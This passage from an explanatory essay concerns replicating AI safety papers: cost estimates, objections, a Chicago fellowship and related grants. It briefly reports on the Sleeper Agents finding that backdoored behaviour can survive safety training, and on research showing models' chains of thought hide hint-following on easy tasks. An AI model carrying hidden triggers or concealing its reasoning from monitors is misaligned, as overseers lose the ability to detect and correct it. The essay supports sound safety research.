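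> Claude Code wrote the code and the first draft. We wrote the analysis plan before collecting data and chose the numbers for the known-answer tests. We graded 100 of the 600 replies without seeing the scorer's grades and opened every reference. A fresh Claude session recalculated the main result. Nobody read the data-collection code line by line.

The checks took about nine hours in total. This example is invented so that most of them find something. In a real project, several would probably find nothing. None of the checks shows whether the 300 requests resemble what users will ask.

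### Replication by outsiders

Someone else can also repeat the work. A student researcher at the University of Chicago reported on the forum LessWrong that several well-received AI safety papers were difficult to replicate. According to the researcher, one paper with more than 100 karma (the forum's vote score) was "mostly false" and had good statistics only because of a very specific evaluation setup. The researcher estimated that a junior person could find out in 10 to 25 hours how solid a paper is, and that a small team could check most of the important safety papers for about $200,000 a year.

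The post is weak evidence about how often safety papers fail, because it doesn't name any. The researcher thought it unfair to name a paper without a full explanation, which would take about ten hours. The researcher was still 98% confident the claim would hold up. One commenter said that a claim without examples was indistinguishable from noise. Others agreed that many safety papers don't replicate well.

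One person working 1,800 hours a year could check 72 to 180 papers at 10 to 25 hours each. That estimate is probably too optimistic. Another group said one paper had taken them far longer than 25 hours to examine, and the researcher acknowledged that the estimate left out writing up the results and writing to the original authors. If those tasks tripled the time, one person could check 24 to 60 papers a year, which would still cover a good part of the important ones.

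The most serious objection is that a replication may fail because of the replicator's own bug. One safety researcher who offered to help fund the work divided papers into sound, fragile but basically right, and misleading. The researcher worried that replicators would confuse the last two, because a subtle mistake in the replication can make a fragile result disappear. The student answered that a fragile result becomes misleading if the paper claims more than it showed, or if nobody can reproduce it without knowledge that only the authors have.

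Sometimes nobody can tell which kind a paper is. The Sleeper Agents paper reported that hidden bad behaviours sometimes survive safety training, but many follow-up experiments haven't reproduced this result. One contributor doesn't fully understand why, and noted that the original models weren't public, which makes the work harder to replicate.

The student's *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* addresses the objection that "the replication is just as dubious as the paper itself". The team plans to write the code from scratch using the paper's description, contact the authors if it doesn't work, and publish everything the team tried. If the two sides still disagree, the team will publish the authors' comment with the replication. The student expected most replications to find no more than two very minor problems.

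Replicators now use AI assistants too, so their code can contain all the errors described here. A known-answer test would help them. If their analysis finds the reported effect in artificial data built to contain it but not in the real data, a bug in the analysis is less likely to explain the failed replication, though they may still have run or trained the model differently.

Some of this work has since gone ahead. One person who replied to the original post said they would probably give at least $100,000, and another offered at least $50,000. In the summer of 2026, the student's new group, Second Look Research, ran a fellowship at the university's Existential Risk Laboratory. The announcement, *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, advertised for a full-time cofounder. It does not list a funder or budget for the fellowship, so it is unclear how close the group came to the proposed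 $200,000.

At least one of its replications supported the original paper. Emmons and colleagues had studied Google's Gemini models and found that their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, are misleading mostly on easy tasks. On these tasks, a model can follow a hint in the question without admitting it. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found the same pattern in 11 models from six families and published the code.

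During the fellowship, the group ran into incomplete code, settings that differed from those in the paper, and papers with no public code at all. Writing up a result sometimes took longer than the programming. The group now plans to rerun the experiments it has replicated whenever a major new model comes out, initially with a staff of one part-time undergraduate. It expects each rerun to cost up to $5,000.

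Other funding is on a similar scale. A grant proposal on Manifund, which an adviser has recommended, would pay one person for six months to recompute the main results of public safety evaluations and test whether their verdicts hold when positives are planted. In economics, Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Replication Large Language Model Replication Games* announces $174,112 for randomised trials of AI-assisted replication. Abel Brodeur, who led the comparison of teams with and without ChatGPT, leads these trials too. The grant is nearly as much as the student's estimate for a year of checking safety papers.
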